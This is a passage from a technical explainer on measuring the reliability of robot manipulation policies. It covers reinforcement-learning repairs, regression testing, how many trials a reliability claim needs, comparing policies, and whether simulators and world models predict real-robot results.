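On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one specific failure. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which an earlier version often folded it wrongly, and required the collar to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Removing one failure this way takes a lot of computing and human work. Each round of training in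 the study used about 200 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time on average, and people had to judge the outcomes and reset the scenes.

Later methods need less data. Dong and colleagues trained π0.5 on eight real tasks, including flipping an egg and inserting a flower into a wine bottle, and it succeeded in all 30 trials of each task after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. A robot that fails one time in 20 would still pass 30 trials in a row about a fifth of the time, so this is good evidence of a large improvement but not of near-perfect reliability. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

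*RL Token* (2026) describes a narrower repair. Reinforcement learning trains a small extra network to adjust the large model's action chunks in the hardest few seconds of a task, while the large model stays frozen. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), training on 15 minutes of robot data cut the median time for plugging in an Ethernet cable from 228 control steps to 66. People operating the robot remotely took 146 steps.

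All of these methods depend on an oracle to judge success, because that judgement is the reward. For training, Dong and colleagues used automatic checks that were more than 95% accurate, and a person judged the final trials. If the mug arm is rewarded only for getting the mugs to the tray and loses a point for every step, training will favour fast movements, even ones that splash coffee. Whoever labels the episodes therefore has to count a spill as a failure.

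### Does fixing the failures make the robot more reliable?

Fixing a robot's known failures may not make it more reliable, because the repair may fit only the tests. The Q-DIG results give this concern some support, but only for one of three models. OpenVLA-OFT gained 25 points on unseen instructions from the same search but only 0.7 on those from Embodied Red Teaming, and it got worse at plain rephrasings. The other two models improved on all three kinds of unseen instruction.

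The usual remedy is to keep some failures out of training as a held-out set. The results suggest choosing this set by kind of failure rather than at random. If the mug arm's team trains on failures with ceramic mugs and flasks, it could reserve every failure with a glass mug for the test. The reserved failures then can't help to repair the arm. With only 40 failures, holding back eight leaves 32 for training, and eight give only a very rough measurement.

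A repair may also make a robot worse at tasks it could already do. After the Q-DEG training, success on the unchanged LIBERO tasks fell from 98.4% to 95.6% for π0.5 and from 96.8% to 89.6% for π0-FAST, even though Zhao and colleagues had mixed in some of the original training data to prevent forgetting. When Srikanth and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on plain rephrasings of its instructions, its success with the original instructions fell from 97.4% to 62.2%. The same procedure left π0.5 at 96.8%, so a repair that is harmless for one model may not be harmless for another.

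Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the difficult cases occur. If they make up a share *h* of real use, the repair improves overall success when

*h* × gain > (1 − *h*) × loss, or *h* > loss / (loss + gain).

The table applies this to both studies, with the gain measured on held-out failures from the same search.

| Training | Loss on original tests (points) | Gain on held-out failures (points) | Break-even share of difficult cases |
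|---|---|---|---|
| Q-DIG, π0.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 6% |
| Q-DIG, OpenVLA-OFT | 3.6 | 25.0 | 13% |
| Q-DIG, GR00T N1.6 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 36% |
| Q-DEG, π0.5 | 2.8 | 43.8 | 6% |
| Q-DEG, OpenVLA-OFT | 2.4 | 21.9 | 10% |
| Q-DEG, π0-FAST | 7.2 | 1.3 | 85% |

For most of these models, the repair improves reliability if difficult cases are moderately common. For π0-FAST, it would almost certainly make a real robot less reliable. So the claim holds for only some repairs, and a team can't tell which ones without knowing the operating conditions.

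Software engineers catch such losses with a regression suite, a collection of tests that the system has to pass again after every change. For a VLA model, the suite should cover every permitted task and include varied scenes. Standard scenes alone would have missed the damage that extra training did to π0.5 in the experiment by Ide and colleagues. The team should also set a limit for each task, not only for the average. GR00T's average success rate across all the instructions tested (one original and six unseen per task) rose by 15.5 points, even as its success rate on the original instructions fell by 12.2 points. Contact with a guest needs its own limit because success with more mugs doesn't make up for it.

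A suite of ten tasks with 50 episodes each would take under three hours at VLATest's simulation speed. On the real arm, at two minutes per episode including the reset, it would take almost 17 hours, and somebody would have to be there to put the mugs back. Some training methods make damage less likely. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original pre-trained model, because the model could drift if they continued from the latest version. They also train a separate model for each task, so a café that wanted its arm to wipe tables as well would need a second model. *RL Token* freezes the large model, which confines most of the change to one phase of one task, although the method can involve some further training of the large model before and after.

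A test set also stops giving an unbiased measure of reliability once a team uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the mug arm's model, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests them all in the same 100 scenes. The best version will probably score around 95% by luck alone. If the team picks that version and publishes its score, the score will overstate the arm's reliability, even though no test scene entered the training data. The held-out failure set and the regression suite both have this problem if the team uses them to choose between versions.

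The remedy is a sealed set of fresh scenes, drawn from the operating conditions, which the team runs once on the version it has already chosen. If the team then studies the failures to fix them, it needs a new sealed set for the next version. New scenes are easy to generate in a simulator, but on a real table someone has to set out each one. More robot owners may soon have to pay for this testing themselves, because since October 2026 users of Physical Intelligence's beta service have been able to upload their own data and fine-tune its models. A café that fixed its robot arm's failures by fine-tuning would have to pay for the regression suite and the sealed set, and perhaps for re-approval.

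## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The number of fresh scenes a team needs in its sealed test set depends on the reliability it wants to claim. A reliability claim states a failure probability per task or per hour, the operating conditions, and a confidence level. For the mug arm, it might be "fewer than 1 failure per 100 mugs, on this café's tables with this version of the model, at 95% confidence". The confidence level describes the method used to calculate the interval. If many teams each calculated a 95% interval for their robot, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate.

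The unit of a reliability claim, such as a movement or a whole task, matters as much as the percentage. The robot that Rachman and colleagues describe, which makes 10,000 movements a day, would still make ten mistakes a day if 99.9% of its movements succeeded. If clearing a mug takes 20 movements and any mistake spoils the attempt, a 99.9% success rate per movement gives only 98% per mug.

### Intervals and runs without failure

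Suppose the arm clears a mug in 45 of 50 trials. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the arm would succeed 45 or more times in 50 trials only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, 45 or fewer successes would be equally rare. With 450 successes in 500 trials, the interval narrows to 87–92.5%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

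The interval for the 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial would be 80% to 99.9% if the robots made 25 attempts, and 94.6% to 97.1% if they made 1,000.

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on a robot's failure rate. If an arm fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. So 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and showing a success rate of at least 99.9% takes about 3,000. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence, and how long those in the first column would take on the real arm at two minutes per trial.

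| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 100 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 hours |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test, it gives an unreliable arm a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

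A robot that only just meets the claim will almost always fail such a test. An arm with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The chance is 22% at a success rate of 99.95% and 74% at 99.99%. A manufacturer that wants a good chance of passing at the first attempt therefore needs an arm that fails about a tenth as often as the claim allows, or a longer test that allows some failures.

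These figures also assume that trials are independent, but trials run on the same afternoon share the same light, mugs and camera position. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per session and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a session. If *ρ* is 0.05, 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 500 independent ones when run in 30 sessions of 100, and to about 2,070 when run in 300 sessions of ten.

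### Rare harms

The arm can hurt someone at any moment when a person is within reach, so harm is naturally measured per hour. If dangerous events happen at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous event. A fleet of 500 robots running 20 hours a day would need 300 days.

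The model would have to stay unchanged for all 300 days, but Gemini Robotics 2 had a successor after 103. In that time, the 500 robots would have run for 1.03 million hours, enough to support only a claim of fewer than 2.9 dangerous events per million hours. The test would also put the people around the robots at risk. If the true rate were ten per million hours, the fleet would cause about 30 dangerous events over the 300 days.

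*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem for systems such as aircraft controls, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. That is an average of one failure per ten billion hours. Testing a single unit, an engineer would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units, the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten units.

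Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. These models use the improvement from past repairs to predict how reliable a program is after the latest one. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This approach looks even less promising for a VLA model, because it assumes steady improvement, and retraining that repairs one weakness can damage other skills.

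Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. By one calculation, testers could check a program that receives one input a month in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller gets about ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than normal operation. According to the same analysis, somebody must also decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

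The mug arm's target of one event per million hours is much easier. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the arm's target rate is ten times that. A company with 500 arms in service could collect the evidence within a year, but it would have to put the arms among people to do so. Testing in simulation would avoid that risk. If each episode represents a minute of work and takes the 19.8 seconds reported in VLATest to run, 1,000 graphics processors could simulate 3 million hours of work in about six weeks. The result would be useful only if simulated hands and coffee behave enough like real ones.

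In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car does no worse takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Showing that it does better can take far more. They put the range at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe, as measured by deaths and injuries.

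Specialists in software reliability had reached much the same view. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

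### Near misses, prior evidence and staged deployment

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are more common, since seat belts and air bags will still keep most of them from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could cover that in a year.

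The equivalent for the mug arm would be near misses, such as the gripper passing within 2 cm of a hand. If one near miss in 1,000 causes an injury, then one injury per million hours corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours. Ruling out a higher rate takes only 3,000 hours without a near miss, which ten arms would complete in 15 days. But the method saves time only when the ratio comes from elsewhere, because showing that it is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 near misses without an injury. At one near miss per 1,000 hours, that would again take 3 million hours. Bishop could take the ratio from ordinary cars, which have the same seat belts. For a robot arm, it could come from a physical limit on the gripper's force and laboratory measurements of what that force does to a hand.

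Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate this. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the mug arm causes one dangerous event per ten million hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it causes one per 100,000 hours. After 100,000 hours without an event, which 500 arms complete in ten days, the 10% falls to 4%. The engineers can then be 96% confident in a claim that would take 3 million hours to establish from the test hours alone.

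The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the engineers had given the bad case a 50% chance, 27% would remain after the same 100,000 hours. If the bad case were two events per million hours, the original 10% would fall only to 8%, because a slightly too dangerous robot looks almost the same over that period as a safe one. The post's author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. This is a serious difficulty for a VLA model, because engineers have good grounds for confidence in a force limiter but much weaker grounds in the case of a network they retrained last week.

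Some evidence of reliability will come only from use, so robots can be deployed in stages. Kalra and Paddock called for new test methods and for regulation that adapts as evidence arrives. A café chain could start with ten arms that handle only cold drinks, then add hot coffee, and then add more cafés. Starting small limits how many people an early fault can hurt, but it gives limited assurance about the next stage. After 30 days, the ten arms have run for a total of 6,000 hours. If nothing has gone wrong, a rate of one dangerous event per 2,000 hours is still just compatible with the record, and that rate would produce three events on average in the next 6,000 hours. The cold-drink stage also provides no evidence about the risk of spilling hot coffee.

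### Comparing two policies

Often a team only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. This still takes many trials, because the uncertainty in each version's success rate adds to the uncertainty in the difference. If the new version clears 45 of 50 mugs and the old one clears 40, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 80% to 90%, the team needs about 200 trials of each version. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robotics studies typically run between 10 and 60 trials per setting.

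The person who resets the table can also bias the result, for example by turning the handles towards the gripper when the favoured version is about to run. In a blind, randomised trial, a program picks the version for each attempt and the operator doesn't know which one is running. Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) used this design in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* to study large behavior models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once. The team trained these models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 200 per combination in simulation.

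The Toyota team reported a probability distribution for each policy's true success rate. They first treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the results. For 45 successes in 50 trials, this gives a 95% range of about 79% to 96%. They marked two policies as different only if a statistical test, adjusted for the number of comparisons, found a difference between them.

Averaged over tasks already seen in training, the further-trained large models beat the single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. The difference was much harder to detect on individual tasks. Across 16 simulated tasks, the large model was significantly better in three and worse in one under normal conditions, and better in ten and worse in one under changed conditions. In the other 12 tasks under normal conditions, 200 runs per policy were not enough to show which policy was better.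 The task where the large model did worse under normal conditions was turning a cup upside down, in which the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs.

The Toyota team warn that their absolute success rates mean little, because they made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success so that differences between policies would show. Their distributions also describe only one trained copy of each policy. Retraining on the same data could produce a better or worse copy, and running more trials on the first copy would not reveal that.

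Fixing the number of trials in advance leads to unnecessary trials when one policy is obviously better, but stopping as soon as the result looks convincing is worse. If a team compares two equally good policies at the usual 5% level after every 20 trials, up to 100, it will find a false winner about 14% of the time. Snyder and colleagues point out that adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test has the same effect, and they call this practice p-hacking.

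A sequential test allows for the repeated checks. The crudest version divides the permitted error among them, so a team that plans five checks uses a 1% level at each. STEP, the method of Snyder and colleagues, is more economical:

1. The team chooses the permitted error rate, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials it can afford.
2. It runs both policies once and updates three numbers: the successes of each policy and the number of trials so far.
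3. A precomputed rule assigns every combination of these numbers to one of three decisions: the new policy is better, the old one is better, or continue. The rule keeps the total risk of a wrong verdict below the permitted rate for every possible pair of true success rates.
4. If the trials run out without a verdict, the test abstains.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, and saved more than 160 simulated runs in a comparison over several tasks. It still assumes independent trials, so if a café always tested the old version in the morning and the new one in the evening, it could confidently conclude that one version was better when the difference came from the sunlight.

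Laboratories can also share the work. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) built a network of seven academic institutions that own the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random. An evaluator sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction, and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, names the better one and explains the choice. The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons.

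To turn these preferences into a ranking, one could use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability *θ* and sets the probability that A beats B at *σ*(*θ*_A − *θ*_B). Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. This ignores the fact that an easy task hardly separates two policies. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, where group *t* has frequency *ν*ₜ and difficulty *τ*ₜ and each policy has an adjustment *ψ* for it:

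P(A beats B) = Σₜ *ν*ₜ · *σ*(*θ*_A + *ψ*_At − *τ*ₜ) · [1 − *σ*(*θ*_B + *ψ*_Bt − *τ*ₜ)].

Each term is in effect the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. With a single group and no adjustments, if A's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 2 and B's exceeds it by 1, A wins 24% of the time and B wins 9%. On a task that is easier by 3, A wins 1.8% of the time and B wins 0.7%, so nearly every comparison is a tie.

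To check the method, Atreya and colleagues ran every policy on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 episodes. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than one from the same number of episodes of conventional testing at a single site. RoboArena is better evidence for choosing between models than a fixed benchmark, because the scenes vary far more and no single laboratory controls the outcome. But it doesn't provide a failure rate for the café, because evaluators choose tasks they find interesting and the best of seven policies may still drop one mug in five.

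### Industry figures

A December 4, 2026 headline on HumanoidMegaHub read "RoboForce hits 99.9% success". RoboForce builds robots for physically demanding, repetitive industrial work and is developing its own foundation model, according to SiliconANGLE's *RoboForce raises $52M to develop physical AI robots for industrial labor* (2026). The headline doesn't include the task, the number of trials or the definition of success. If the robot failed once in 1,000 attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 99.4% to 99.997%, so its true failure rate could be more than five times the 0.1% that the headline implies. A buyer would also need to know whether an attempt was a single grasp or a whole job, whether a second try counted as a success, and whether anyone helped the robot.

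Other companies have published figures that outsiders can check. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils 'breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI'*, reports that the Dyna-1 model folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate above 99.4%. That rate allows about four failures in 700, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 98.5% to 99.8% for the success rate. This is good evidence of reliability on one task at one workstation over one day.

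In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced average success rates of 99% on tasks where its previous model had reached 64%. Generalist's *GEN-1* also lists how many times in a row the robot did each task "without intervention". The last column applies the zero-failure calculation to those runs.

| Task | Times in a row | Success rate shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | above 99.8% |
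| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | above 98.5% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | above 98.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | above 97.0% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | above 96.6% |

Only the block-packing run is long enough to show 99% reliability by itself. Even these limits are generous, because a robot can fold a shirt badly and carry on without intervention. They also assume that the company fixed the length of each run in advance. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 43% chance of achieving 86 successes in a row at least once in 1,000 attempts. Nothing suggests that Generalist selected its runs from longer series of attempts, but a buyer should ask how many attempts came before and after each run.

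The improvement over the previous model is easier to believe than the exact success rate, since a few dozen trials can reveal a 35-point gap. IoT Tech News notes that the models that reached 99% had been trained further on each task, so the figure doesn't predict how GEN-1 would do on a task it hadn't been trained on. Generalist acknowledges that not all the tasks it tried reached 99%, and that some would need a higher rate to be useful.

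Large fleets could settle such questions quickly. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which are specialised for warehouse work, now unload about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At that pace, the fleet handles the 3,000 boxes needed for a 99.9% claim in under 40 minutes. A week without a dropped box would show a drop rate below about one in 270,000. But calculating the fleet's reliability would require the number of failures as well as the 50 million boxes unloaded.

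## Whether simulated tests predict the real robot

A simulator can run thousands of trials in a few days, but those trials support a reliability claim only if simulated results carry over to the real robot. Simulator validity is the extent to which they do. People often treat it as one property, although it covers three separate claims:

- the simulator puts policies in the right order, from best to worst;
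- it gives the right success rate for each policy;
- policies fail in it for the same reasons, at the same stage of the task and under the same changes as in reality.

Suppose three versions of the mug arm's model clear 50%, 60% and 70% of the mugs in the café, and 80%, 85% and 90% in a simulator. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, so a team can use it to choose the best one. But it overestimates that version's success rate in the café by 20 percentage points. It also misrepresents why the arm fails. Most failures in the café are spills on the way to the tray, but the simulated mugs are all empty, so most failures in the simulator are missed grasps. Engineers who study the simulated failures will therefore work on grasping instead of spills.

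### Measuring agreement

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups. They judged it by two measures that many later studies have adopted. Pearson's correlation, *r*, shows how closely the points follow a straight line when one plots each policy's simulated success rate against its real one. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) weighs each ranking mistake by the real difference between the two policies. For *N* policies with real success rates *R*,

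MMRV = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| · *v*ᵢⱼ ),

where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the simulator swapped the mug arm's 50% and 60% versions, each of those two would have a violation of 0.10 and the 70% version would have none, so MMRV would be about 0.07. Reversing all three would give 0.17.

With the original figures for the mug arm, *r* is exactly 1 and MMRV is 0, even though the simulator overstates every success rate by 20 to 30 points. A simulator can therefore score perfectly on both measures while getting the success rates badly wrong, and neither measure depends on how the policies fail. Li and colleagues wanted only a simulator that shows which policy is better, and said that it would always be an imperfect proxy.

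The researchers replayed recorded commands on the simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until its path matched the real arm's. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours onto the objects and the arm. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colouring, but succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with one of the adjusted versions. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than RT-1-X, so the weakness seen in simulation also existed on the real robot.

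Across three tasks with Google's robot, *r* averaged 0.924 and MMRV averaged 0.056. One of the six policies was RT-1 at the start of training, and including such a weak policy makes a high correlation easier to reach.

SIMPLER has predicted real results less well for newer policies. *AutoEval* (2025) found that a policy called Open-π0 performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink, but had a high success rate on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, a simulator with more realistic images. The differences between simulators are uncertain because the study tested only five policies, with five real episodes per policy, task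 and type of change. FATE-VLA and most of the oracle studies ran in SimplerEnv, SIMPLER's software, and given the 0.40 correlation, their rankings of policies may not hold on real robots.

The same study compared what makes policies fail in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects, which would have led a team relying on it to focus on the wrong weakness.

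### Scenes rebuilt from video

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, build a simulator from the place where the robot will work. For the café, the procedure would be:

1. Someone films the table for a few minutes, with a printed calibration board in view to fix the scale, and films the robot separately.
2. Software fits a large number of small coloured discs to each video, so that together they look right from any angle. This is 2D Gaussian splatting. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine.
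3. A generative model turns photographs of each mug into a three-dimensional object.
4. The user places the mugs in the scene and writes the success check.

This takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually under an hour in total. Because the whole scene is three-dimensional, the program can also render the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, which SIMPLER's flat background photographs don't allow.

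Even with realistic simulated scenes, Jain and colleagues could rank the policies reliably only after briefly training each one on a mixture of real data and about 350 demonstrations from 15 simulated scenes not used in the tests. They then compared the policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in each copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores, which included partial credit for progress, averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, nearly all the same policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the real robot and others poorly.

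The extra training makes the policy tested in the simulator slightly different from the one used in the café. The training also has to be brief, because longer training lowered the correlation between simulated and real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found a similar effect with REALM. Light training raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, but too much training obscured how well the policies generalise.

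### NVIDIA's RoboLab

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* says that taking an hour to build each scene is too slow for a benchmark with hundreds of scenes. In RoboLab, the company's simulator, a user or a language model can assemble a new scene in minutes from a library of about 300 objects. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five policies on 120 tasks in the simulator. The policies had learned to control the robot only from real recordings, so they could not have memorised the simulator. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of episodes, and the other four succeeded in 3.4% to 15.5%.

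Four of the policies also had scores from RoboArena, the network of laboratories that compares policies on real arms, and both tests ranked them in the same order. Two random orderings of four policies match one time in 24, so this is only moderate evidence that RoboLab ranks policies correctly. RoboArena's scores measure relative strength, so they can't be used to check whether 28.0% is the right success rate. RoboLab also records dropped objects, collisions and grasps of the wrong object, which would help the mug arm's engineers if real failures followed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues left comparisons of individual tasks and movements for later work.

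### Video models as simulators

A world model can replace the physics engine by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. Google DeepMind's Veo video model, which exposed the dangerous behaviour described earlier, works this way. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* also compares eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 ordinary combinations of scene and instruction, both in the generated videos and on real robots. The video model ranked the versions accurately but, as in the edited scenes, underestimated their success rates. Developers can therefore use it to choose between versions of a policy, but not to tell a café owner how often the arm will succeed.

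Other video models have done worse and better. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, which is openly available, misranked their policies (an MMRV of 0.22) because its images were often wrong when the robot touched something. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's scores for eight policies, using 100 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each. Its test was easier in one respect, because the world model was given each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image.

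A simulation can correctly predict how often a policy succeeds but still misrepresent how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the failures that policies showed in seven world models with those in two conventional simulators and on a real humanoid. For one of the simulators, the world models' estimates of how often policies fail through bad planning or clumsy execution were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Even the world model that best tracked success rates did poorly at identifying the stage at which each policy tends to fail. When a small change to the scene sharply altered a policy's success, 95.2% of the world models' results understated the difference.

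### Errors that a world model and a policy can share

Training data probably explain part of this. Operators record demonstrations to teach policies, so most recordings show success. They include many examples of a gripper closing around a mug and lifting it, but few of one closing a centimetre to one side. A policy trained on such recordings is most likely to fail in situations they lack, and a world model trained on similar recordings has the least data for predicting what happens there. It may then generate a video of the robot succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the world model's video showed a clean lift. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) also found that generated videos often overstate success, and lists failures that depend on contact as a remaining problem.

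Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether a world model could predict the failures of a real arm that picks up and places cups. They altered the movements of successful runs, for example by loosening the grip, ran them on the arm and kept those that failed. A world model that they had trained further on successful runs alone made predictions that resembled success for 27 of 30 failures. If the training data contain only one action sequence for each starting scene, a model can predict the outcome from the scene without using the action. Adding the altered runs and their true outcomes to the training data reduced the number to 10 of 30.

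The repair failed on LIBERO's long tasks, where the retrained model was still no better than chance at telling failures from successes. The bias can also be towards failure, as Veo's low success rates show, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

### Contact, soft objects and people

A physics engine doesn't learn from the policy's training data, but contact is hard to simulate because tiny errors can change the outcome. A finger that lands a millimetre higher on a mug's handle may slip instead of holding, and friction changes when the mug is wet. SIMPLER used typical friction values for each material, and PolaRiS used the physics engine's default contact settings.

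Jain and colleagues tested the effects of simulated images and simulated arm movements separately. A policy's performance didn't drop when it received real camera images and the real arm followed simulated joint movements. It fell by about 25% with simulated images and real movements. The objects in the test of simulated movement were real, so the result shows only that the arm's own motion was simulated accurately, not that grasps were.

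Soft objects are harder to describe than rigid ones. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a mug, but a crumpled napkin needs the positions of thousands of points, and its movement depends on how the fabric bends and stretches. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real results on tasks such as packing a soft toy and routing a rope. The simulator's physics and colours needed careful tuning, and the results do not cover liquids such as hot coffee.

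People pose a different problem because they react to the robot. A guest who sees the gripper coming may pull a hand away or hurry to grab the mug first, but a recorded hand motion can't respond to the robot. Simulating these reactions requires a model of human behaviour, and checking that model means running the robot close to people, which is the risk the team used a simulator to avoid.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

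A team can use an inaccurate simulator if it measures the error. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots under the name SureSim. In its simplest form, with *N* simulated runs and *n* scenes that the team runs both in simulation and in reality,

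corrected success rate = (simulated success rate over *N* runs) + (average of real − simulated over *n* pairs).

Suppose the mug arm succeeds in 82% of 10,000 simulated runs. The team then sets up another 50 scenes in both the café and the simulator. The real arm succeeds in 33 of them (66%) and the simulated arm in 40 (80%). The simulator overstates success by 14 points on these scenes, so the corrected estimate is 82% + (66% − 80%) = 68%. This is 2 points higher than the real arm's 66% because the 50 scenes were slightly harder than average in the simulator.

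The estimate's precision depends on whether the simulated and real runs agree scene by scene. The table shows two ways the same 50 pairs could have turned out, with approximate 95% margins.

| | Outcomes linked | Outcomes unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs succeed | 32 | 26 |
| Only the simulated run succeeds | 8 | 14 |
| Only the real run succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Both runs fail | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected estimate | 68% ± 11 points | 68% ± 18 points |

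The 50 real runs alone would give 66% ± 13 points. If the simulated and real outcomes are linked, the correction narrows the margin as much as 20 more real runs would. If they are unrelated, it widens the margin, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. The overall success rates are the same in both columns, so the team can tell which case applies only by comparing individual pairs.

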